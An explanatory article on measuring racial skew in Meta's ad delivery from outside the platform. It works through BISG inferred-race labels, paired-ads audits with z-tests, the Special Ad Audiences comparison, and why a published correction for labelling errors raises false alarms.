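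The weak reading can be true while the strong one is false. Suppose there are 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users, and BISG labels 70% of each group correctly. The embedding tracks race more closely, with 90% of Black users in type X and 90% of white users in type Y. The platform shows a job ad to 5% of type X users and 15% of type Y users. Suppose also that BISG mislabels every Black user in type Y and every white user in type X, as it might mislabel a Black user who lives in a mostly white suburb.

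| Users | Number | With embedding X | Who see the ad | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled Black | 700 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Black, labelled white | 300 | 200 | 25 | 8.3% |
| White, labelled Black | 300 | 100 | 35 | 11.7% |
| White, labelled white | 700 | 0 | 105 | 15% |

The weak reading holds here, since the embedding is right about race 90% of the time and BISG 70%. The strong reading fails, because Black users whom BISG labels white see the ad at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 5% for correctly labelled Black users. That rate is still closer to 5% than to the 15% for correctly labelled white users, so in that sense delivery is "closer" to true race.

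Being closer is not enough for the audit. The ad reaches 6% of all Black users and 14% of all white users, a true gap of 8 points. An auditor with only the labels finds rates of 7% and 13%, a gap of 6 points. Under the strong reading, labels that are wrong 30% of the time in each group would shrink the gap to 40% of its true size. An auditor who relied on that would divide 6 by 0.4 and report a gap of 15 points, almost twice the true gap.

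The proofs in Imana and colleagues use the strong reading at the step where they count viewers. If $q$ is the delivery rate without skew, $S$ the skew parameter and $F$ the false discovery rate among $u$ people labelled Black, they put the expected number who see the ad at

$$u\,q\,\big[(1-F)\,S + F\,(2-S)\big]$$

Here $S$ multiplies the rate for every Black person, $2-S$ multiplies the rate for everyone else, and the label affects neither rate. In the example, $q$ is 10%, $S$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 0.3, so the formula predicts that 84 of the 1,000 people labelled Black will see the ad, but the table shows 70.

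The strong reading can also hold without the weak one. An embedding that was right only 60% of the time would satisfy the strong reading if, within each racial group, its errors were unrelated to BISG's. The audit's correction would then work even though the embedding was a worse guide to race than surname and address. The argument that behavioural data are rich therefore supports the weak reading, but the audit depends on whether the two sets of errors are related within each group. Checking this directly requires an audience with both true race and BISG labels recorded.

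McCartan and colleagues separate two assumptions, which helps show how demanding the strong reading is. The first is that surname and place explain the whole connection between race and the outcome. They consider this reasonable for an algorithm only if BISG includes all the information the algorithm uses, and BISG leaves out nearly everything in an embedding. The second is that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. They find this more credible in most settings, unless someone makes decisions based on names. For ad delivery, it would mean that two Black users in the same ZIP code have the same chance of seeing an ad, regardless of their surnames.

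The second assumption concerns only people in the same place, but the audit pools people from many ZIP codes, and the BISG label depends partly on where they live. The strong reading therefore generally holds only if Black users in mostly white areas see the ad about as often as Black users in mostly Black areas. Surnames can also cause problems, especially for broad groups. McCartan and colleagues point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a higher income and to live in the eastern United States. If an ad's delivery depended on income or region, it would reach Guptas at a different rate from other Asian Americans.

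### Taste, income and place

In a simpler description of the whole process, race plays no part. The model predicts clicks from what people have done, and people who have done similar things get similar predictions. On this view, an ad for a gospel concert is delivered according to people's taste for gospel music, an ad for an expensive flat according to signs of income, and an ad for a local clinic according to location. Each may happen to reach one racial group more than another.

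This correctly describes how one person comes to see an ad whenever race is not an input. The system treats people according to their behaviour, even when that behaviour is unusual for their group. In the table above, 100 of the 1,000 Black users have embedding Y, which is typical of white users, and they see the job ad at the same 15% rate as white users with that embedding.

Even accurate predictions can produce skewed delivery. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) list different baseline rates of engagement among the main causes of the skew. Citing earlier work, they note that when groups engage at different rates, forcing equal delivery would reduce the platform's performance even if its predictions were perfect.

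Taste alone can skew an ad's audience by race, even when the platform's embedding is nearly useless for identifying race. Suppose that 60% of Black users and 40% of white users like gospel music, and that fans of either race click on the concert ad 2% of the time and other people 1%. Black users then click 1.6% of the time on average and white users 1.4%. An embedding that records only this taste reproduces the whole difference, because race doesn't affect clicks among people with the same taste. Yet guesses of race based on this embedding would be right only 60% of the time. A skewed audience is therefore poor evidence that a platform's embeddings identify race well.

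The choice between these descriptions matters to an auditor because they can imply different errors. Suppose a taste varies between racial groups but, within each group, is unrelated to surname or neighbourhood. Delivery that follows this taste also behaves as if it followed true race, so the strong reading holds and the audit's correction works.

Delivery that follows place is the difficult case. Suppose a city has two ZIP codes with 1,000 users each, one 80% Black and 20% white and the other the reverse. The platform shows a job ad to 5% of users in the first and 15% in the second, regardless of race. The ad reaches 7% of Black users and 13% of white users, a 6-point gap. Now suppose surnames reveal so little that BISG labels everyone in the first ZIP code Black and everyone in the second white. The auditor finds a 10-point gap. Imana and colleagues prove that labelling errors make an audit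 understate skew, but their proof depends on the strong reading, and in this example the errors make the audit overstate skew. Correcting for the 20% of labels that are wrong would raise the estimate to almost 17 points.

Delivery that follows income is probably an intermediate case between delivery that follows taste and delivery that follows place. Among Black users, those in mostly white areas may have higher incomes, and BISG is more likely to label them white. An ad that followed income would then reach them at a different rate from other Black users, but the labels would track that difference less closely than they track a ZIP code. The loan example in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, which guesses race from location, also depends on differences within neighbourhoods. If, in most neighbourhoods, members of the advantaged group are more likely to get a loan than their neighbours from the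 disadvantaged group, an estimate that weights outcomes by the guessed probabilities understates the overall disparity.

Competition among advertisers can skew delivery even when predicted clicks are the same. Corpus and Koenecke cite ads for science and technology careers that reached more men than women because women cost more to reach. Auditors can largely rule out this explanation by comparing two ads that face the same rivals, but this does not separate the effects of taste from those of income or place.

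People often can't tell from their feed which of these a system has followed. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper about recommendation algorithms, Brown (2026) imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one. But she may see it because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Similarly, a Black user may see ads that seem meant for Black people because of their past clicks or because of where they live.

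Brown also discusses complaints from Black Netflix users in 2018 that film suggestions seemed tailored to their race. Brown treats this as an unintended effect of a system that uses whatever categories help predict engagement. Those categories may match race, or they may have no common name, such as users who are similar mainly because they recently bought a novelty sweater. An embedding might contain thousands of such patterns, some of which correlate with race, though none corresponds to it.

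The claim that delivery behaves *as if* it conditioned on true race is about who sees the ad. The audit needs the strong reading of this claim, which allows people of the same race to see the ad at very different rates as long as those differences are unrelated to BISG's labels. The claim does not require any number inside the model to represent race, or anyone at Meta to have intended the result. It also does not mean that race causes people to click. If a Black user had reported being white on a voter registration form and done everything else the same, the embedding and the bids would not have changed.

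## Measuring racial skew from outside with paired ads

Outside auditors can't see inside Meta's auction, but like any advertiser they can buy ads and read Meta's reports on who received them. Researchers call an audit limited to this access a black-box audit. The usual design is the paired-ads audit, which runs two ads at the same time to the same audience and compares who receives each. Ali and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Imana and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on inferred race, call it the only known way to isolate the delivery algorithm's role.

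### The procedure

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta shows for-profit college ads to relatively more Black users than public college ads.

1. Choose two ads that offer much the same thing but that the algorithm may associate with different racial groups. Black students make up 25% of the student body at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The auditors paired three colleges of each kind, all with online part-time degrees and fairly open admissions, so that a viewer's qualifications and distance from the campus would matter little. The ads showed a campus or a logo, with no faces, and had the same headline apart from the college's name.
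2. Build an audience from a voter file that records race. Meta reports the market area, a group of counties, in which people saw the ad, and the auditors used this in place of race. The auditors took 15,000 Black voters from one set of market areas in and around North Carolina, including Raleigh, and 15,000 white voters from another set, including Charlotte. They uploaded the list, and Meta matched it to accounts.
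3. Run both ads at once with the same budget, objective and schedule. Each college ad had $50 and ran for 24 hours, with the objective of sending people to the college's website.
4. Read race from region. A viewer in Raleigh counts as Black and a viewer in Charlotte as white. The auditors ignored viewers anywhere else, and they counted people, so someone who saw an ad five times counted once.
5. Compare the share of Black people among the two ads' recipients.
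6. Swap the regions, taking white voters from the Raleigh group and Black voters from the Charlotte group, and run everything again.

### D and the z-test

If $n_{1b}$ Black people and $n_{1w}$ white people saw the first ad, the Black share of its recipients is $s_1 = n_{1b}/(n_{1b}+n_{1w})$. The second ad's share $s_2$ is defined in the same way, and the skew is

$$D = s_1 - s_2$$

Some difference will arise by chance, so the auditor divides $D$ by its standard error:

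$$Z = \frac{D}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people each ad reached, and $s$ is the Black share of both ads' recipients combined. Suppose each ad reaches 2,000 people, and 56% of the first ad's recipients and 50% of the second's are Black. Then $D$ is 0.06, the standard error is 0.0158 and $Z$ is 3.8. Imana and colleagues predicted the direction of the skew in advance, so they used a one-sided test, in which a $Z$ above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

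To pass, $D$ has to exceed about 2.6 percentage points with 2,000 people per ad and about 8 points with 200, so a small audit can easily miss a real skew. The test also assumes that the two sets of recipients are independent, which isn't quite true because some people see both ads. If each ad reached a random 2,000 of 30,000 people, about 130 would see both.

When half the audience is Black and only the first ad is skewed, the skew parameter $S$ is the multiplier for Black users and $2-S$ is the multiplier for white users. A fraction $S/2$ of the first ad's recipients are then Black, compared with half of the second ad's. The size of $D$ is therefore $|1-S|/2$, or 6.5 percentage points when $S$ is 0.87.

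### What pairing rules out

A single ad's audience can be uneven for reasons that have nothing to do with the ad. More Black users may be online that day, or other advertisers may be bidding more for white users. Both ads in a pair run under the same conditions, so if both audiences are 60% Black, $D$ is zero and the auditor reports no skew.

Competition can help explain a difference between paired ads, so Imana and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that competition and market forces cannot. Suppose the best rival ad is always worth 8 cents for white users and 6 cents for Black users, and Meta's model predicts that every user has a 2% chance of clicking on one college ad and a 1.4% chance of clicking on the other. At $5 a click, the ads are worth 10 cents and 7 cents, so the first reaches both groups and the second reaches only Black users. $D$ is large even though neither prediction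 varies by race.

Equal budgets probably limit this effect, because Meta's automatic bidding can bid more for an ad that is underspending. In the first college test, the two ads reached 1,919 and 2,016 people for the same $50, which suggests they were about equally competitive. An auditor should check these totals before attributing $D$ to predictions about particular users.

Pairing also does not remove real differences between the two advertisers. Imana and colleagues note that family ties to a college's alumni and familiarity with its brand could make one ad more relevant to some users. They reduced these effects by choosing non-elite colleges and targeting people in a state with no special connection to those colleges.

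The two ads also compete with each other for the same users. Ali and colleagues found similar skews when they targeted all US users, a much larger audience in which the ads would compete less, so they concluded that this competition mattered little.

### Where the measurement can go wrong

When an advertiser uploads a list of people, Meta can show the ad only to those it can match to an account, and it matches some groups more often than others. In their 2025 evaluation of the Variance Reduction System, Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters. They estimated how many of each group Meta had matched by uploading the groups separately and taking the midpoints of the size ranges Meta reported. The matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white. An auditor who ran one ad and expected an even split would have found a 7-point skew against Black users even if the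 delivery algorithm had added none.

Comparing two ads removes most of this problem. With an $S$ of 0.87, the difference between the ads would be 6.3 points in the uneven audience, compared with 6.5 in an even one. But if the audience were much more uneven, with only 20% of it Black, the difference would fall to 3.9 points. Pairing also can't make the matched users representative of everyone on the list.

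Location is a more serious problem, because within one audience race and region coincide exactly. Ali and colleagues give the example of people in Wilmington being interested in cheap houses and people in Charlotte in luxury rentals, whatever their race. Swapping the regions deals with this. If race contributes $r$ to the difference between the ads and region contributes $g$, then approximately

$$D_{\text{original}} = r + g, \qquad D_{\text{swapped}} = r - g$$

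The average of the two results estimates $r$, and half the gap between them estimates the size of $g$. Imana and colleagues also ran their college ads with whole states as the regions, using voters from Florida and North Carolina. For one for-profit college, 52% of the ad's recipients were Black with the original audience and 70% with the swapped one. The difference between its share and the paired public college's changed much less, from 12 points to 17. The estimates are therefore about 14.5 points for race and 2.5 for region.

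The swap can't separate race from neighbourhood. In both Raleigh and Charlotte, Black and white voters may live in different parts of the city, with different shops and local ads. If delivery follows neighbourhood, $D$ will be positive in both versions of the audience. The skew by race would still be real, but the result wouldn't show whether behaviour or address produced it.

Some people on the list will also be away from their home region when they see the ad. Ali and colleagues found that about 10% of delivery fell outside their chosen regions. The fraction was similar whatever they advertised, so the out-of-region delivery probably did little to distort the comparison.

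The size of the audience may also affect the result. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), an audit of political ads on Facebook, suggests that in a small audience the platform may run out of people with opposing politics to whom it considers the ad relevant, and then deliver mostly to the advertiser's own side. Ali and colleagues found the opposite pattern for gender, with stereotypically masculine and feminine images producing a larger gap when the ads targeted the whole country. An auditor therefore can't assume that a skew measured on 30,000 people would be the same on 3 million.

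Few states' voter files record race, so most of the evidence concerns registered voters in North Carolina. Public agencies that check their own campaigns often have only the platform's demographic labels. Corpus and Koenecke point out that the leading audit methods leave out people whose demographic data are missing, and that on Google these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

### Audits of job, housing and college ads

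Ali and colleagues began with ads for lists of the year's best albums. White users made up 45% of the audience for a general list, 80% for a country music list and 13% for a hip-hop list. The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five images: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman and a picture without people. Across the five images, the lumber ads reached a mostly white audience, and the janitor ads reached an audience that was over 75% Black. Most of the 55 comparisons between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

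The job ads did not have a swapped-region check. All the white voters in that audience came from the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and all the Black voters from other parts of the state, so a regional interest in lumber work could account for some of the difference. It is unlikely to account for most of it, because the most extreme lumber and taxi ads differed by 47 points, far more than the regional effects in the college audit.

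The housing ads did have the check, a generic ad linking to Google that ran at the same time. The housing ads varied in price and in whether the property was for rent or for sale, and the white share of their audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses. Without the generic ad, the luxury rental ad would have looked heavily skewed towards Black users. But the generic ad reached roughly the same racial mix, so the ad for cheap houses was the one that stood out.

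The college audit ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Besides the neutral ads, Imana and colleagues ran ads that the colleges had used. They chose an ad with a Black person's face for each for-profit college and one with a white person's face for each public college, because such faces were the most common in that college's advertising.

| For-profit college and public college | Black share of students | D with neutral ads (original, swapped) | D with the colleges' own ads (original, swapped) |
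|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 79% and 7% | 6, 7 points | 10, 11 points |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 29% and 2% | 3, 2 points | 12, 13 points |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 42% and 7% | 4, 5 points | 9, 12 points |

The for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users in all twelve tests, and the difference was significant in every test except the swapped version of the neutral American InterContinental test. Six tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive when there is no skew. The auditors therefore also applied Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, and their conclusions did not change.

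With neutral ads, the skew was larger for pairs whose student bodies differed more. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the algorithm had learned from each college's past students and advertising. With the colleges' own ads, the order changed, and American InterContinental had the largest skew. The faces probably mattered more than the colleges' histories in those tests, though the text of the ads also changed.

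Imana and colleagues also tested ads for three for-profit colleges that, according to the US Department of Education, had been sued or fined for deceptive marketing. The ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the paired public college's ad. The skew was significant for two of the three pairs. A lawsuit against Meta later drew on the study.

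The 2025 evaluation of the Variance Reduction System instead paired two copies of the same ad, one with the system on and the other with it off. With the system off, the racial mix of an ad's viewers differed from the auditors' estimate of the eligible audience's mix by more than 10 points in all 18 tests. The auditors skipped the swapped-region check to save money, and they gave each copy its own audience so that the two would not compete.

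### What happens when the platform removes the attribute

In all of these audits, the delivery algorithm used whatever inputs Meta gave it, and an auditor can't remove an input to see how the result changes. But a 2019 legal settlement made that kind of comparison possible for a related Facebook targeting tool.

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a source list from an advertiser, such as its customers, and found other users who resembled them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued, Facebook agreed to build Special Ad Audiences, a restricted version for housing, employment and credit ads. Both versions remained available, and *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared the audiences they produced from the same source lists.

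The settlement's terms, which Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) quote in an early version of the paper, barred the restricted tool from using age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and the "interested in" field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and neither list includes race. The comparison therefore tests the effect of removing gender and age themselves, but for race it tests the effect of removing several possible proxies, of which ZIP code is probably the strongest.

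**Gender and age.** The researchers built seven source lists of 10,000 New York voters each, ranging from all women to all men. From each list they had Facebook create a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience of about 2.3 million people, the smallest size available. They showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine. This reverses the paired-ads design by varying the audience instead of the ad.

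With an all-male source list, men made up over 99% of the people reached through the Lookalike audience and over 95% of those reached through the Special Ad audience. With an all-female list, women made up 96.1% and 91.2% respectively. Delivery skewed towards men with both tools, since even an evenly split source list led to an audience that was about 70% male. The results for age were similar. Removing the age field changed the average age of the people reached by at most six years, with the largest change for a source list of people aged 65 and over.

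**Race.** The region method doesn't work here, because the new audiences are spread across the country and the race of most members is unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead used the estimates Facebook gives advertisers of how many people they can reach in a day, without running any ads. They built a source list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina and a separate reference list of 900,000 others, and did the same for white voters. If $L$ is an audience that Facebook created and $V$ is a reference list, the share of $V$ that belongs to $L$ is

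$$\text{overlap} = \frac{N(L) - N(L \text{ excluding } V)}{N(V)}$$

where $N$ is Facebook's estimate of the number of people reachable. In the researchers' example, a Lookalike audience has a reach of 397,000, which drops to 360,000 when the advertiser excludes the white reference list. The list has a reach of 81,000 by itself, so about 46% of its reachable members are in the audience.

| Source list | Tool | Overlap with Black voters | Overlap with white voters | Ratio of same-race to other-race overlap |
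|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% | 3.4 |

In this table, the restricted tool separates the groups at least as well as the original. When the researchers repeated the test with other randomly chosen source lists, they found no significant difference between the tools for white lists, while for Black lists the Special Ad audiences were slightly more skewed. Dropping ZIP code and the other fields did not reduce the racial skew.

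The original tool may have hardly used those fields, which would explain why losing them made little difference. That would not weaken the main result. To find an audience that is 62% of one group of voters and 12% of another, the restricted tool must have had information related to race in its remaining inputs, which Facebook described as "online behavior and activity".

The experiment resembles a crude probe of Facebook's user data with true race as the label. We can treat the Special Ad audience built from Black voters as a test for whether a North Carolina voter is Black. It includes 62% of the Black voters and excludes 88% of the white ones, a balanced accuracy of 75%. A purpose-built probe would probably do better, because Facebook's tool selected people who resembled the source list and wasn't designed to distinguish Black voters from white ones. But nobody outside the company knows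 whether the tool used the same embeddings as ad delivery.

Location also seems to have played a large part. The audiences contained 1% of the US population, so an audience chosen without regard to place would have included about 1% of each reference list, but even the lowest overlap in the table is 10%. The tool was evidently finding people in or connected to North Carolina, which the settlement allowed by permitting region as an input. If it could pick out a state that well, it may also have inferred neighbourhoods from people's behaviour without using ZIP codes. The racial skew could then come partly from where people live, which BISG also uses.

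Sapiezynski and colleagues call their race results suggestive, because most members of the new audiences were not in their voter records. The evidence for gender and age is stronger, since Facebook reported both for everyone the ads reached.

They also tried the restricted tool as an employer might, to find people similar to its current staff. They used about 11,000 accounts linked to Facebook's own staff email addresses as the source list. When they showed a generic job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people who saw it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random users. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the people who saw the ad were more male than the workforce the audience was modelled on.

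Delivery can add to the skew from targeting. Sapiezynski and colleagues showed three job ads to the audience built from random users. Men made up 54% of recipients for the generic ad, 66% for the ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 28% for the ad for supermarket jobs. An employer who used the restricted tool with a balanced source list could still reach a skewed audience.

### Which inputs could produce the skew

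These results show that Meta's systems can skew ad delivery by race when the advertiser has not targeted by race, and that removing the obvious fields may change very little. Identifying which information produces the skew is harder. Researchers have had more success tracing it to parts of the ad than to information about the user, because they can change one part of an ad at a time.

Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. When they targeted these ads at all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the masculine versions and about 45% men for the feminine ones. Viewers couldn't have responded differently to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically. The researchers also swapped the pictures on two running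 ads, and the gender mix reversed within an hour although click rates had not changed noticeably. Both experiments concerned gender, but the same kind of classification would explain why faces increased the racial skew of the college ads.

Imana and colleagues suggest that for-profit colleges have long targeted ads at Black people, so Meta's models have more records of Black users interacting with these colleges and now predict more interest from similar users. These users could be similar in taste, income or neighbourhood, and a positive $D$ would not show which.

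The voter file gives the auditor each person's true race, so $D$ measures skew by true race whichever explanation is correct. The strong reading of the claim is about whether BISG's labels matter among people of the same race, so a positive $D$ is not evidence for it. Paired-ads audits so far have put all the Black voters in one region and all the white voters in another, without separating voters BISG would label correctly from those it would mislabel.

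## Correcting an audit for errors in inferred race

Most US states' voter files do not record race, so an auditor working outside North Carolina and a few other states has to infer it. The paired-ads design stays the same, except that the auditor picks the people for each region by BISG label instead of recorded race. Some of those labels will be wrong. In their 2025 paper on inferred race, Imana and colleagues show that wrong labels hide skew if delivery follows true race, and they propose a correction. The correction gives a usable estimate of the size of the skew, but its significance test produces far too many false alarms.

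Statisticians had already developed corrections for inferred race in fields such as lending and tax auditing. Most of these corrections need each person's race probabilities alongside that person's outcome. A lender knows which applicants it refused, but Meta tells an advertiser only how many people saw the ad in each region, so an ad auditor has to correct the totals.

### The model

The auditor uploads a list of $U$ people, half labelled Black and half labelled white. Without skew, everyone has the same chance of seeing an ad, the delivery rate $R$. (In earlier formulas, $R$ stood for a person's race.) The first ad is skewed, so it reaches Black people at the rate $RS$ and everyone else at the rate $R(2-S)$, where $S$ is the skew parameter. The second ad is neutral, so its $S$ is 1.

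Two error rates describe the labels:

- $p$ is the share of people labelled Black who are not Black. This is the false discovery rate for the Black label.
- $q$ is the share of people labelled white who are Black.

The list also includes people who are neither Black nor white, each labeled as one or the other. The model assumes that the first ad reaches them at the same rate as it reaches white people. They make up about 3% of each half of the list in North Carolina, so the assumption matters little there, but it would matter more in a state like California.

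### Why wrong labels hide skew

Imana and colleagues prove two theorems about this model. If $S$ is 1, the expected skew is zero whether the auditor uses true race or labels. If $S$ is not 1, the skew measured with labels is smaller than the skew measured with true race. They had at first expected that labelling errors could either hide or exaggerate skew, but changed their minds after working through examples.

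The size of the effect follows from counting the first ad's recipients. Write $d$ for $1-S$. The expected numbers are

$$n_{\text{labelled Black}} = \tfrac{U}{2}R\,[1 - d(1-2p)], \qquad n_{\text{labelled white}} = \tfrac{U}{2}R\,[1 + d(1-2q)]$$

The second ad reaches equal numbers under each label, so half of its recipients are labelled Black. Let $D$ here be the second ad's Black share minus the first's, which makes it positive when the first ad under-delivers to Black users. Then

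$$D_{\text{measured}} = \frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p-q}{1+d(p-q)}$$

With true race, $D$ would be $d/2$. The denominator is close to 1 when the skew is modest, so

$$D_{\text{measured}} \approx D_{\text{true}} \times (1-p-q)$$

The factor $1-p-q$, called $k$ from here on, is the real difference in racial make-up between the two halves of the list. A share $1-p$ of the people labelled Black are actually Black, as are a share $q$ of the people labelled white. With perfect labels, an auditor compares a group that is 100% Black with one that is 0% Black, and $k$ is 1. If the halves are actually 70% and 20% Black, $k$ is 0.5 and the measured skew is about half the real skew.

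As long as $k$ is positive, measured skew is also in the same direction as the true skew, on average. The direction would reverse only if the half labelled white contained a larger share of Black people than the half labelled Black.

*ℓBISG* (2026), another study of inferred race, finds the same pattern when analysts assign each person a single race and then compare outcomes within one place. The bias in the estimated disparity is proportional to the misclassification rate and has the opposite sign to the true disparity, so it disappears only if the labels are perfect or there is no disparity. This result assumes that names make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, much as the theorems about ads assume that delivery follows true race.

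### A worked example from North Carolina

To get realistic error rates, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 people from North Carolina's voter file. They labelled a person Black or white if the BISG probability for that race was above 50%. Of those labelled Black, 47.3% were white and 3.0% belonged to other groups, so $p$ is 0.503. Of those labelled white, 14.4% were Black, so $q$ is 0.144. The factor $k$ is therefore 0.353.

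If an auditor uses these labels to select 15,000 "Black" and 15,000 "white" people, the audience actually contains about 9,600 Black people and 19,500 white people. Suppose $R$ is 0.065 and $S$ is 0.87, so that each ad reaches roughly 2,000 people.

| | Audience built with true race | Audience built with BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| First ad's recipients counted as Black | 848 | 976 |
| First ad's recipients counted as white | 1,102 | 1,065 |
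| Black share of the first ad's recipients | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Black share of the second ad's recipients | 50% | 50% |
| $D$ | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| $z$ | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The test statistic is far above the 1.64 needed for significance when the audit uses true race, but below it when the audit uses inferred labels. The skew barely changes the number of recipients labelled Black, which is 976 for the first ad and 975 for the second. Only about half of the people with that label are Black, so the gain in recipients in one half roughly cancels the loss in the other. The skew that the audit still measures comes almost entirely from people labelled white.

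These are expected values, and the results of a real audit would vary around them. An auditor using inferred race would get a significant result in about 40% of such audits, compared with about 99% for an auditor using true race.

### How the correction works

Imana and colleagues estimate the number of Black and white people who saw each ad and then rerun the test on those estimates.

1. Measure $p$ and $q$ on a sample of people whose true race is known.
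2. Run the ads and calculate the share of people under each label who saw the first ad. Call these shares $x$ for the Black label and $y$ for the white label.
3. Solve for the rates at which the ad reached people who really are Black and people who are not:

$$\text{Black rate} = \frac{(1-q)x - p\,y}{k}, \qquad \text{other rate} = \frac{(1-p)\,y - q\,x}{k}$$

4. Recover $R$ as the average of the two rates and $S$ as the Black rate divided by $R$.
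5. Multiply each rate by the number of people in that racial group on the list, which gives estimated numbers of Black and white recipients.
6. Do the same for the second ad, and put the estimates into the usual $z$-test.

In the example, $x$ is 6.50% and $y$ is 7.10%. The formulas give rates of 5.65% and 7.35%, so $R$ is 0.065 and $S$ is 0.87, the values used in the model. The first ad reached an estimated 544 Black people and 1,429 white people, so 27.6% of its recipients were Black. The estimated share for the second ad is 33.1%. The corrected $D$ is 5.5 points and $z$ is 3.7. This $D$ is a little below the 6.5 points that true race would give, because the audience is about a third Black and the same $S$ changes the shares less when the audience is uneven.

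The arithmetic also assumes that Meta matched equal numbers of people under each label. If the Black half of the list made up only 43% of matched users, as auditors estimated in the evaluation of the Variance Reduction System, and the auditor assumed an even split, the formulas would give an $S$ of 0.54 for an ad with no skew. Using the estimated numbers of matched users avoids most of this error. Solving for both ads in the same way also helps, because both results then contain the same error, which largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other.

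### What the simulations found

Imana and colleagues tested the correction on simulated ads. They varied $S$ between 0.5 and 1 and computed $z$ with true race, with labels, and with the correction, using the North Carolina error rates. They counted skew as hidden if $z$ passed 1.64 with true race but not with labels. The table gives the range of $S$ in which skew was hidden, at different audience sizes and BISG cut-offs.

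| Audience | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 70% | Cut-off 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 30,000 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| 120,000 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

At 10,000 people and a 50% cut-off, the hidden skew can be large. An $S$ of 0.73 means the ad reaches Black users at 57% of the rate for white users. At 120,000 people, any skew that stays hidden is small, with Black users seeing the ad at no less than about 89% of the white rate. A stricter cut-off also helps, because fewer labels are wrong. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white at the 50% cut-off and 38% were white at the 70% cut-off.

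Within the hidden ranges, the corrected $z$ exceeded 1.64, and Imana and colleagues conclude that their method detects skew that an auditor would otherwise miss. But the simulations could not show how often the method reports skew that isn't there. The published ranges are close to what the formulas give when every count equals its expected value, with no random variation. Without that variation, an unskewed ad has a corrected $z$ of exactly zero, so the test can never produce a false positive.

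### Why the corrected test raises false alarms

The correction uses no new information about who saw the ads. It takes the same two counts per ad and, in effect, divides the difference between them by $k$. Dividing an estimate by a known number divides its standard error by the same number, so their ratio, $z$, should stay about the same. In the example, $z$ rises from 1.4 to 3.7 because the final test treats the 544 Black recipients as if the auditor had counted them.

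If Meta reported each recipient's true race, the 544 would be a real count and the $z$ of 3.7 would be valid. Imana and colleagues prove that their corrected counts match, on average, the ones an auditor with perfect knowledge would obtain. But the corrected counts vary much more than real counts would, because the correction magnifies chance differences along with real ones.

Suppose, for example, that neither ad is skewed. By chance, the first ad reaches 955 people labelled Black and 995 labelled white, while the second reaches 975 of each. The shortfall of 20 is well within ordinary variation, with an uncorrected $z$ of only 0.6. After the correction, $S$ appears to be 0.94 and $z$ is 1.7, so the auditor reports a significant skew against Black users.

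With the North Carolina rates, the corrected $z$ is about 2.6 times the uncorrected one when there is little or no skew. (The multiple is slightly below $1/k$, or 2.8, because the corrected audience is only a third Black.) An uncorrected $z$ of 0.63 is therefore enough for the corrected $z$ to pass the 1.64 threshold. When neither ad is skewed, the test raises a false alarm in about 26% of audits instead of the intended 5%. If the auditor solves for skew only in the first ad and assumes the second is neutral, the false alarm rate is about 20%. Both percentages are new calculations from the paper's formulas, and they assume that the auditor knows $p$ and $q$ exactly.

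A larger audience doesn't fix this, because the corrected $z$ is the same multiple of the uncorrected $z$ at any audience size. An auditor could also get almost the same results in the simulations, including the extra sensitivity, by skipping the correction and lowering the significance threshold from 1.64 to 0.63.

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method models only the expected error and not its variance, which they leave to future work. They single out the omission of uncertainty about the error rates. That is a real gap, but the false alarms would occur even if the error rates were known exactly.

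Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem, since studies often misclassify who was exposed to a hazard. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* notes that errors unrelated to the outcome can be expected to reduce a study's power but not to raise its false-alarm rate, at least in simple cases. The plain $z$-test on labels therefore remains valid if delivery follows true race, though it is more likely to miss real skews. Corrections are still useful for estimating the size of a skew, provided they come with an accurate standard error. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013), for example, corrects an odds ratio for misclassified exposure and calculates the variance of the corrected ratio.

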